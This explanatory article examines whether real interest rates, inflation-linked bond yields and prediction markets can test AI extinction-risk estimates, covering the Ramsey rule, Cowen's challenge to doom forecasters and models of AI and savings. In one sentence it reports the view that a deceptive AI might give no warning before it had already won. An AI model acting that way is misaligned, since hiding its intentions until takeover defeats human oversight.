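# Market interest rates and prediction markets as checks on AI risk claims

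## Checking an AI risk claim against a market price

An AI risk claim is an estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and by when. Such estimates differ widely. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has long doubted such scenarios, pointed out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander's odds make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio's winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and linked to the betting price on the website Polymarket.

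That comparison shows how large Alexander's claim is but cannot test it, because bets on Rubio have almost nothing to do with AI. A test needs a price that should move if AI is dangerous. Most of the attention has gone to interest rates on long-term government bonds and the prices of prediction market contracts.

The usual tools for estimating risk are missing. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this size, so there is no past frequency to consult. Insurance premiums normally put a price on danger, but according to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, neither buyers nor sellers know how to price such a new and poorly understood threat. Insurance Services Office, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, has released a template that excludes generative AI damage from a wide range of claims, and several big insurers have asked regulators to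 let them exclude such threats.

### Who pays for the estimates

Here, a funded researcher is anyone paid to study AI risk, whether by a philanthropic funder, an AI company, a university or a government. Philanthropies that already worry about AI supply a good part of the money. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, writes in *Navigating Transformative AI* that advances in AI "pose serious risks", and it has made more than 480 grants from the fund described there. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropy concerned with global catastrophe, gave out about $34 million in 2025, about 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

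One research group can draw on several such sources at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names both of those philanthropies among the 2025 supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit, along with a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. With this funding, FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. Its managers argue that having several funders protects their independence. It probably does protect them from the whims of any single funder, but it does less to protect them from a belief that all the funders share.

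Critics say people inside AI companies also have incentives to raise alarm. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), contends that insiders who warn of extinction are telling investors how important their own work is. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, made a similar charge in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. He called their appeal "self-serving" because a slowdown could protect established firms from Chinese and open-source rivals. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* rightly reports this as an allegation and adds that Anthropic has spent years warning of catastrophic risk.

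Companies that sell AI also have a financial incentive to reassure people about its risks. They want customers and light regulation, and their leaders spend accordingly. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira discussed the decision by OpenAI's Greg Brockman to back out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund for AI causes.

None of this shows that any particular estimate is wrong. People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for the grants, so their belief may well predate the salary. But an outsider cannot easily tell an honest estimate from one influenced by an employer's interests. A market price looks attractive for that reason, since traders who misjudge an event lose money whoever pays their salaries. The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit", according to Hindustan Times.

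### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. Suppose the US government promises to pay $105 in one year, and an investor buys that promise today for $100. The investor's yield, the yearly return from holding the bond to its end, is 5%. If other investors bid the price up to $102, a new buyer still receives $105, so the yield drops to about 2.9%. Bond prices and yields therefore move in opposite directions.

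The 5% is a nominal rate, a rate in dollars, but a lender cares about what the dollars will buy. If investors expect prices to rise by 3% over the year, they expect $105 next year to buy roughly what $102 buys now. The real interest rate, which is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, is then about 2%.

Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, let us measure the real interest rate without estimating future inflation. The US Treasury issues these bonds, and their payments rise with inflation. Suppose a one-year bond costs $100 and pays $102 plus an adjustment for inflation. The holder receives about $105 if inflation is 3%, and about $108 if it is 6%. Either sum buys what $102 buys today, so the 2% yield directly measures the real interest rate. Traders quote changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a rise from 2% to 2.25% is 25 basis points.

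A small change in the real interest rate has a large effect on the value of money due decades from now. A promise of $1,000 in today's money, payable in thirty years, is worth $552 now if the real rate is 2% a year and $412 if it is 3%, so an investor holding it when the rate rises from 2% to 3% loses about a quarter of its value. Newspapers mostly quote nominal rates and share prices, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose work on AI and interest rates began the current debate, stress that the real rate affects every asset, because an asset's price is the value today of the money it will bring in later.

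### Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. For example, a contract might sell for 20 cents and pay $1 if an AI system causes a nationwide blackout before 2030, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects to collect 30 cents on average, and so has a reason to buy. A trader who thinks it is 10% can pay 80 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if no such blackout occurs, and expects to collect 90 cents on average.

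The more worried trader's purchases push the price up, and the calmer one's push it down. When these balance, the price roughly summarizes the traders' beliefs, weighted toward those who stake more. A price of 20 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 20%, though fees, thin trading and the long wait for payment can create a gap between the two.

A forecasting platform such as Metaculus combines probability estimates without trading. Participants submit estimates, which the platform scores once the outcome is known. They can build a reputation for accuracy, but they lose no money on a bad forecast.

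### Four conditions of neutrality

Advocates of the outside check want an incentive-neutral source, meaning one whose producers gain from being accurate and gain nothing from the answer being high or low. For the check to work in practice, the source must also be independent of the people whose estimates it is meant to test, and there must be enough money and attention behind the number to make it informative. Sources meet some of these four conditions but not others more often than talk of "the market" suggests.

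**A reward for accuracy.** Pinker earns his living outside AI research, so he is independent of the people he criticises. Alexander challenged him to a public debate for money, and Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. He may be right about debates, but he loses nothing if his scepticism turns out to be mistaken. Alexander also loses nothing if his estimate of one in three is wrong, as long as he only states it.

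Every trader acquires a stake in what other people believe about a risk. Fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped to lift the shares of the cyber-security firm CrowdStrike, which Hindustan Times reports more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times the firm's forecast earnings. People who buy the shares lose money if the threat turns out to be small, so they have a reason to judge it accurately. But once they own the shares, they also profit whenever other people become more frightened, with or without good reason. The defence of markets is that traders choose a side after forming a view, and that anyone who thinks the fear is overdone can bet against it. That defence is weaker where such bets are difficult to make.

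**Independence from the people under scrutiny.** Forecasters with a good scoring record may have strong reasons to be accurate and no reason to prefer a high number to a low one, but somebody has to pay for their work. EA Funds, a philanthropic grant-maker, says in *Transformative AI Fund* that its new fund will focus mainly on reducing global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The fund will finance supporting areas, including forecasting, alongside AI safety research. Coefficient Giving also runs both a forecasting fund and an AI fund. A funder that pays for both a risk estimate and the check on it doesn't necessarily influence the result of either, but it does have a say in which questions forecasters answer.

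**Enough money and attention.** Government bond markets have more money behind them than any prediction market, and most bond traders have no tie to AI safety philanthropy, but they may not think about AI extinction at all. In September 2026, days after the heads of the AI companies had called for a slowdown, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* advised bond investors that loss of control over AI "is not the event they should be worrying about" and put government borrowing, inflation and oil at $108 a barrel ahead of it. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a critic in the discussion of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that this might persist because no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, since the only advice that could follow is that clients should spend their money sooner.

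Private bets tend to have the opposite problem, in that the bettors pay plenty of attention to the question but stake hardly any money. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Bet On It, 2026), the economist Bryan Caplan reports that he paid Greg Colburn $250, which Colburn will return as $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Both men have thought about the question and will lose something if they are wrong, but a bet of this size between two people reveals only their own opinions.

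How far bond and prediction markets meet all four conditions is an empirical question, which market enthusiasts cannot settle by definition.

### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes on the blog Marginal Revolution, applies the idea to the forecasters themselves by asking why people who expect a catastrophe have not bet on one. He was asking this before the current argument about AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Why aren’t you busy selling short?* (2017), he put the question to people who feared that Donald Trump's presidency would end in fascism, and reported that he had yet to hear of anyone who was short. (Short sellers borrow an asset and sell it, and profit if they can buy it back for less.) He repeated the challenge to political pessimists in Marginal Revolution's *“But are you short the market?”* (2022), and contrasted them with Argentines, who go to the trouble of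 opening dollar accounts abroad because they really do distrust their economy.

Advisor Perspectives ran a column in November 2023 with the core of the AI argument, which is that the risk of doom does not show up in market prices and that anyone who expects doom could probably profit during some intermediate period of alarm. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen then listed ten common excuses for not making such a bet, including that nobody can know when the world will end and that money is useless afterwards. He was criticizing the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

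Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keeping the rest of one's savings invested as before. A put is the right to sell at a fixed price, which in this case would be far below the current market price. If a share index stands at 100, a put with a fixed price of 70 is cheap because it pays only after a severe fall. If the index drops to 40, the put pays 30. The buyer borrows nothing and can lose only the cost of the option.

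The trade can pay off before any catastrophe if other investors become frightened in time. Many of the people Cowen argues with deny that they would, since a deceptive AI might give no warning until it had already won. Cowen replies in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that to say prices will not fall in advance is to predict that no future event or argument will persuade even a few more investors. That raises the question of why his opponents are so confident now. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he adds that people who buy puts out of savings and die before cashing them in have not lowered their standard of living.

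This is a good answer to someone who claims near-certainty on the basis of public evidence, but a weaker one to someone who expects a boom with a 10% chance of disaster. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy, for instance shares in the chip-maker Nvidia or options that pay if the whole market soars. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, and for an investor that belief outweighs the smaller chance of extinction. New evidence of AI's power could therefore alarm people and raise share prices at the same time. Cowen can correctly reply that worriers are free to hold the shares and also buy a few puts, though few of them seem to have done so.

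People who predict AI doom but don't trade on that prediction may be inconsistent or merely bad at finance, but their failure to trade is little evidence about AI. Cowen's larger claim is that market prices are a "testing referendum" on predictions of doom and, he says, offer them "basically" no support. Share prices are hard to interpret this way because a boom and a catastrophe would push them in opposite directions. Real interest rates may be a cleaner test, since Chow and colleagues argue that expecting either outcome would raise them. Liron Shapira, who debates AI doom for a living and rejects most of Cowen's case, titled one segment of his discussion with the writer Robert Wright "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

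## Why expected transformative AI should raise real interest rates

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. The post gave the most exact version of the idea that AI forecasts can be checked against market prices. That November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) set out the theory at greater length and added data. Other economists now cite a June 2026 version of the paper.

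They define transformative AI as technology that changes the human condition at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They divide it into aligned AI, which pursues the goals people want it to pursue and raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, because they will barely miss the money then, and people who expect to be dead by then will have no use for it. The first case reflects what economists call consumption smoothing, the wish to spread spending evenly over time. If enough people hold either belief, they lend less, and borrowers must pay a higher real interest rate. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compares the effect to the market for apples, where a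 smaller supply means a higher price.

The other steps concern the bond market. Chow and colleagues start from the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so that no one can reliably profit from knowing it. If there were good public reasons to expect transformative AI within thirty years, the real rate on a thirty-year bond should therefore already be high. At the end of 2022 the American thirty-year real rate was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in the next thirty to fifty years, or the bond market was badly wrong. (Whether anyone could profit from correcting it is a separate question.)

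### Deriving the interest rate

Chow and colleagues illustrate the effect of extinction risk with a loan. Suppose someone believes that humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year, and that otherwise her income will stay the same. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she expects to repay only $5, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay the loan. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when she would owe $20 and expect to repay $10.

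The general rule comes from asking when a person has no reason to lend either more or less. She consumes an amount c₀ this year and c₁ next year. Her marginal utility, written u′(c), is the extra satisfaction she gets from one more dollar of consumption when she already consumes c. Lending a dollar today costs her u′(c₀). Next year she gets back 1 + r dollars, where r is the real interest rate, and each of them brings her u′(c₁), provided she is alive. Let δ be the chance that humanity dies out during the year. Let ρ be her impatience, the rate at which she marks down next year's satisfaction simply because it comes later. Her lending is at the right level when the cost equals the expected benefit:

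u′(c₀) = (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ)

We still need to know how fast marginal utility falls as she gets richer. The usual assumption is that each 1% rise in consumption lowers it by γ percent, where γ is the curvature of utility. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. When consumption grows at a yearly rate g, the condition becomes:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

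In the loan example δ is one half and both ρ and g are zero, so 1 + r equals 2 and the rate is 100%, as it should be. When the yearly figures are small, multiplying these terms gives nearly the same answer as adding them, and the rule simplifies to:

r = ρ + δ + γg

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus the yearly chance of extinction, plus growth multiplied by the curvature of utility. This is the Ramsey rule, which usually has no separate term for extinction. Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in the discount rate, ρ. The symbol σ stands for the curvature in their forum post and for its inverse in their paper.

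For a rough calculation, Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% a year and γ at 1. Ordinary growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. No real rate in the data they collected was above 5%. The size of the increase depends heavily on γ, which economists usually estimate at about 0.5 to 5. Growth of 30%, if certain, could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from 16% to 151%.

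The rule applies only to long-term rates. Over a year or two, prices and wages adjust slowly, so a central bank that raises the real rate will slow the economy. High real rates then go with low growth, the reverse of the long-run pattern. Chow and colleagues therefore look at bonds with maturities of ten years or more.

### The stochastic discount factor

The Ramsey rule treats future growth as certain, whereas an AI risk claim gives a probability. To deal with uncertainty, economists use the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the standard result for an asset that makes a single payment. Its price is the average, over all possible states, of the payment multiplied by the discount factor in that state:

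price = E[M × Y]

Here Y is the payment, M is the stochastic discount factor, and E is the probability-weighted average. An inflation-linked government bond that pays one unit in h years has Y equal to 1 in every state, so its price is E[M] and its yield is E[M]^(−1/h) − 1. With shares, news about AI can change Y as well as M.

The discount factor is low in states where people are rich, since an extra dollar means little to them, and high in states where they are poor. Andrews and Farboodi point out that it should be zero after extinction, on the reasonable assumption that investors do not value payments that arrive when no humans are left. They add that it could also be zero in an economy so abundant that everyone can consume without limit.

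If impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1 and growth is certain to be 2% a year, a promise to pay $1,000 in today's money in ten years is worth $743 now, a yield of 3.0%. Impatience alone lowers the value to $905, and the rest of the discount arises because people will be about 22% richer when the payment arrives. If growth is certain to be 30% a year, people will be almost fourteen times as rich, and the same promise is worth $66.

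Now suppose investors see a 10% chance of extinction within the ten years and ordinary growth otherwise. The payment is worthless in a tenth of cases, so they will pay a tenth less, or $668. Spread over the ten years, a loss of a tenth amounts to about 1.05% a year, because 0.9895 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.9. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years therefore adds about 1.05 percentage points to the ten-year real rate. (Yields compounded once a year, as in the table below, show a slightly larger rise, from 3.02% to 4.11%.)

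| What investors expect over the next ten years | Price today of $1,000 due in ten years | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year, for certain | $743 | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | $668 | 4.1% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% growth | $675 | 4.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction, 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% growth | $601 | 5.2% |
| 10% chance that consumption ends at half its ordinary level, otherwise 2% growth | $817 | 2.0% |
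| 10% chance of extinction, 10% chance that consumption ends at half its ordinary level, otherwise 2% growth | $743 | 3.0% |

A 10% chance of an enormous boom raises the yield almost as much as a 10% chance of extinction, and the two bond prices differ by only $7. A dollar is worth very little to people who are fourteen times richer, and nothing after extinction. Putting average growth into the Ramsey rule overstates the yield. A 10% chance of 30% growth and a 90% chance of 2% growth average out at 4.8%, which would imply a real rate of 5.8%. The correct yield is 4.0%, because a dollar paid in the boom adds very little to the bond's price.

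The conversion from a probability of extinction to percentage points depends on the date attached to the claim. If the risk falls evenly across the period, it adds the following to the real rate on a bond of that length:

| Chance of extinction | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.51 points | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
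| 20% | 2.23 points | 0.74 points |
| 33% | 4.05 points | 1.35 points |

Scott Alexander's range of one in five to one in three is in the last two rows. If he expected the danger spread over thirty years, investors who agreed with him would want roughly 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points more on a thirty-year bond. If he expected it all within a decade, they would want two to four points more on a ten-year bond. A claim without a date can't be converted into a change in rates. A danger that investors expect only after 2036 would not change today's ten-year rate.

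### What the bond market was rejecting in 2023

Chow and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation with published forecasts. They took yearly probabilities of transformative AI from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They put the chance that such AI would be unaligned at 15%, the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy. They assumed that the economy would grow by 1.8% a year without transformative AI.

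With no chance of transformative AI, their model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every horizon. Cotra's probabilities raise the thirty-year rate to 5.9%. The actual rate was 1.6%, so the model's estimate was too high even without AI. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this as a known fault of such simple models, and rely on the three-percentage-point difference between the two results. I think that is the right comparison, but it assumes that whatever makes the model's estimates too high would have stayed the same if investors had come to expect transformative AI.

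Shorter timelines would have raised rates far more. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5. A 10% chance by 2043 would have added half a point.

Raising the chance of unaligned AI from 0% to 100% in the model increased the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Bond traders who agree on when AI will arrive would therefore ask for almost the same yield, whether they are sure it will be beneficial or sure it will kill everybody.

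Expecting explosive growth and expecting extinction both raise real interest rates, which is a serious limitation for anyone using rates to check a risk claim. The argument began as a check on timelines, meaning forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. For that purpose it helps that the two effects point the same way, because otherwise they might cancel out. But a claim of a 10% chance of extinction concerns only one of the two outcomes, and a high real rate can't confirm it, because optimism about growth would produce the same rate.

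Andrews and Farboodi offer a partial way to separate the two. Extinction wipes out every payment due on a given date, so a higher chance of it should lower the prices of all assets that pay on that date by the same percentage, leaving the ratio between any two of them unchanged. If the ratio moves, investors must have changed their minds about something besides extinction. If both prices fall and the ratio stays the same, investors may have come to see extinction as more likely, or they may have come to see unlimited abundance as more likely, since the discount factor is zero in that case too.

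### A ceiling, if the other terms are known

A low real interest rate is more informative than a high one. Expected growth and extinction risk both raise the rate, so the observed rate limits how much of the two combined investors can be expecting. Calculating that limit requires subtracting the effects of everything else that influences the rate.

Halperin said on 31 March 2026 that the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%. If investors have no impatience and expect no growth, the whole 2.75% could be extinction risk, which adds up to a 56% chance over thirty years. If impatience accounts for one point and ordinary growth for another, 0.75 points remain, and the maximum chance of extinction falls to 20%. If impatience is 1% and growth 1.8%, as Chow and colleagues assumed in 2023, their sum already exceeds the observed rate, and none of it can be attributed to extinction risk. All three sets of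 assumptions fit the same bond price. Any part of the rate left over after impatience and ordinary growth must also include the effect of hopes for an AI boom.

One force that lowers the rate is precautionary saving, the extra saving people do because the future has become more uncertain. If growth is normally distributed, the Ramsey rule gains the term −½γ²σ², where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. If γ is 2 and σ is ten percentage points, this term lowers the real rate by two percentage points. Transformative AI would probably increase uncertainty as well as average growth, and the added uncertainty would work against the rise in rates.

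People who fear a catastrophe that leaves survivors also have a strong reason to save now, because they could be poor later. Chow and colleagues accept that such disasters probably lower real rates. In the last two rows of the bond table, a 10% chance that consumption ends at half its ordinary level lowers the ten-year yield by about one percentage point. Adding a 10% chance of extinction brings the yield back to exactly 3.0%, the same as if nobody expected a catastrophe. So the ceiling holds for extinction only if investors aren't also worried about lesser disasters, and many people who fear extinction fear those too.

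Past real rates give some idea of how large the other terms are. The British rate of −2.4% in 2021 is impossible under the simple rule unless people expected to become much poorer or preferred later satisfaction to earlier. Something else must have been lowering it by several points. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that professional forecasters' estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States fell by just over two points before the pandemic. Economists mostly explain that decline by slower productivity growth, ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies. A two-point move is as large as the effect of an 18% chance of extinction within ten years.

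AI can also raise rates when no one expects 30% growth or death. Halperin notes that companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and that this is probably already pushing up rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote a 2026 speech by the Federal Reserve governor Barr, who expects AI to increase both business investment and lifetime earnings. He said that higher expected earnings could lead households to save less. This is also consumption smoothing, but in response to a much milder boom than the one Chow and colleagues have in mind.

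The check therefore works best against extreme claims. Population ageing also affects real rates, and it could mask a half-point rise but not a thirteen-point one. Halperin calls the exercise a "simple gut check". He thinks real rates are strong evidence against growth of 10% or more in the near future, but says it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expect growth of 5%. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would be even harder to detect, because it adds only about a third of a point to real rates.

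### Interest rates and growth in the data

Chow and colleagues' simplest evidence for the theoretical link between growth and real rates is a comparison of real rates on inflation-linked bonds with later economic growth. They use American bonds from 1999, British from 1985, Australian from 1995 and Canadian from 1991. They plot the real rate on the last trading day of each year against average annual growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years, with Australia and Canada only in the 10-year comparison. Higher rates preceded higher growth at all three horizons.

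The points on these graphs are much less independent than they look. Growth from 2000 to 2019 and growth from 2001 to 2020 share nineteen years. With data ending in 2022, a twenty-year comparison has to start by the end of 2002, so there are at most four for the United States, and they overlap almost entirely. The four economies also tend to speed up and slow down together. Chow and colleagues list these problems and treat the graphs as suggestive.

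Their larger data set, from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters, covers 89 countries over about thirty years. The forecasters give ten-year expectations for inflation, growth and consumption, which let Chow and colleagues estimate real rates even in countries that have never issued inflation-linked bonds. They adjust each rate for the risk of government default by subtracting an allowance based on the price of insurance against it. They also drop observations with very large jumps between surveys.

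Where forecasters expected consumption to grow one point faster, the real rate was 0.65 points higher on inflation-linked bonds and 0.19 points higher on the survey-based measure. Chow and colleagues put more trust in changes over time, because a constant error in measuring one country's rate drops out. When they compared changes between consecutive surveys, over two years, and over five years, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in the real rate of between 0.2 and 1 point, averaging 0.53. However, expected growth explained at most about a tenth of the variation in real rates in these regressions.

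Earlier researchers often found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues blame this partly on those researchers' practice of estimating expected inflation by projecting past inflation forward. In September 2023 that method would have forecast 3.7% inflation for the United States, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A one-point error in expected inflation produces a one-point error in the real rate, enough to hide the relationship. Their criticism is fair, although their own survey-based measure also gives the weakest results.

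None of this proves that expected growth causes high rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test causation using patents. News of a valuable new patent should make people more optimistic about growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market, so any rise in real rates that followed would be good evidence of causation. The introduction to the November 2023 paper lists patents among its methods, but the section on them contains only the words "In progress." The abstract of the December 2024 version, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), says that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version more cautiously, as showing a positive correlation across countries.

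### From ordinary growth to 30%

Even if the correlation is causal, it comes from economies whose long-run growth was nowhere near 30%. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to their graphs and used it to forecast average growth over the next ten years from real rates at the end of 2022. The American rate of 1.6% gave 2.6% growth, and the British rate of −0.2% gave 0.7%. They warned that this was taking the line "far too seriously". At a real rate of 5%, the top of their data, the line gives growth of about 6%, so using it for growth between 6% and 30% is extrapolation.

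The extrapolation is safer for the direction of the effect than for its size. If people save less when they expect to be somewhat richer, it would be odd for them to save more when they expect to be enormously richer, at least if they all share in the gains. Moving from 2% to 30% growth adds 28 percentage points. At the average estimate of 0.53, that would raise the real rate by about 15 points, and at the lowest survey-based estimate of 0.19, by about 5. Even the smaller increase would take rates well outside the range of recent decades. Chow and colleagues rely on this when they argue that such an enormous change would outweigh the effects of ageing and everything else.

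The argument is convincing for investors who are nearly certain of a boom, but not for those who see a 10% chance of one. Even in a boom, a dollar can't be worth less than nothing, so a 10% chance of a boom can't raise the ten-year rate by more than the 1.05 points that a 10% chance of extinction would add. The rise is 0.96 points with γ at 1 and 0.73 with γ at 0.5. The regressions make little difference to this result, and an effect of about a point is no bigger than ordinary movements in real rates.

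### Do people who expect to die sooner save less?

No comparable graph exists for extinction, because nobody has a record of how its true risk changed from year to year. Chow and colleagues searched the literature and found essentially no evidence on real rates and existential risk. They looked at individuals instead, reasoning that a person who expects to die early has the same motive to spend as one who expects everyone to die.

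Two of the studies they cite come from Malawi. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler studied a new AIDS therapy that greatly lengthened lives and reached some places earlier than others. People who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In the other study, Malawians who had underestimated their own life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers gave them accurate information. This is probably the best evidence of the group, since the researchers changed only what people believed, not their health.

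A study by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found that people who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth dropped sharply between 1946 and 1953, and years of education rose by about 3% for every extra year of life expectancy. In a US survey, people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after allowing for income, attitude to risk and cognitive ability.

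This evidence supports the claim that expecting to die early weakens the motive to provide for the future. But several of the studies measure schooling rather than financial saving, and people with Huntington's disease may leave college for reasons other than a short life expectancy. Extinction risk could reduce saving more than these studies suggest, because a dying person may have children to save for, while human extinction leaves no heirs. None of the studies shows that people change their saving because of a danger as abstract as rogue AI, and none examines an economy-wide interest rate.

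Surveys from the Cold War come closer, because a nuclear war would have threatened everybody at once. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues describe a few papers that found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. They cite one such result in their later paper, a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s that found lower national saving where fear of nuclear war was greater. But they also write there that greater fear of nuclear war is linked to a higher savings rate, the opposite of what the theory predicts. That may be a slip, since they present the surveys as support. Either way, the evidence is thin, because one of the surveys had 431 respondents and nuclear war would probably have left survivors who could have used their savings.

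Extinction risk should make a rational person save less, because she can enjoy money spent today whether or not the world ends later, but can enjoy savings only if it doesn't. She might instead ignore the risk, reasoning that her savings matter only if she survives. She would then save too much by her own standards. Real people may still reason this way, and if most of them do, extinction risk will affect interest rates less than the formula implies.

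### How well the market combines information

Even if all of this is right, bond prices are informative only if traders have thought about AI or have reason to find out. Chow and colleagues defend this assumption with cases where prices revealed something that was not yet public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible supplier before any official finding. When the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat. Lithium was a secret ingredient of the bombs. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, worked this out from share prices, and RAND suppressed his paper.

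In both cases, someone who knew the answer could profit within days or weeks. Thirty-year interest rates are different, and Chow and colleagues list tests of long-horizon forecasting by markets among the research still to do. Readers of their post argued about a case from 2020. American share prices began to crash on 20 February, although forum members had been warning about the coronavirus since late January. Some commenters saw this as proof that market prices can fail to reflect a danger that well-informed amateurs have noticed. Others replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence of spread abroad. If so, the delay in responding to this familiar kind of threat was a matter of days.

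Any test of whether a price is right also tests the theory of what the right price would be, a problem that Chow and colleagues attribute to the economist Eugene Fama. A low real rate may mean that transformative AI is far off, or that investors haven't understood how close it is. It may also mean that investors do expect it, but that the link between AI and interest rates is weaker than the Ramsey rule implies. The link may even be negative, as in the economist Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

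## Models in which AI lowers interest rates or leaves them unchanged

The Ramsey rule describes an economy with one typical household. That household earns the wages, owns the companies, holds the government's bonds and shares in whatever growth AI brings. It never doubts that the government will repay it, and in the future it can have more of the goods it already buys. Since 2025, several economists have modeled AI without one or another of these assumptions. In most of their models, AI can lower the real interest rate or leave it roughly unchanged, but in one the rate rises much further than Chow and colleagues calculate.

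### A race to own capital

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, drops the assumption that people keep their wages. In his model transformative AI arrives on an uncertain date and does two things at once. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30%, and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owned on the day AI arrived. Apart from a scaling factor, the rule is:

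share of AI labour = (household's capital / average capital)^λ

The exponent λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share, and the model is the same as Chow and colleagues' without the extinction risk. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. Higher values bring the allocation closer to winner-take-all.

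Households now have an extra reason to own capital, and each tries to get ahead of the others. Maresca assumes that they all start with the same wealth and beliefs, so they all increase their saving by the same amount and nobody gains. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off.

More saving lowers the return on capital, because each new machine adds less than the one before, but the bond rate still rises. Only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so a household that lends money instead of buying capital ends up with a smaller share. If a dollar of machinery earns 2 cents a year and the stronger claim on AI labour is worth another 8 cents, nobody will buy a bond that pays less than 10%. Maresca calls the gap between the two rates the strategic premium. It grows with λ, with the chance that AI arrives soon and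 with the wages at stake.

He calculates the rates in the model's first year from two forecasts of when AI will arrive, Ajeya Cotra's and that of the Metaculus platform:

| Forecast | λ | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
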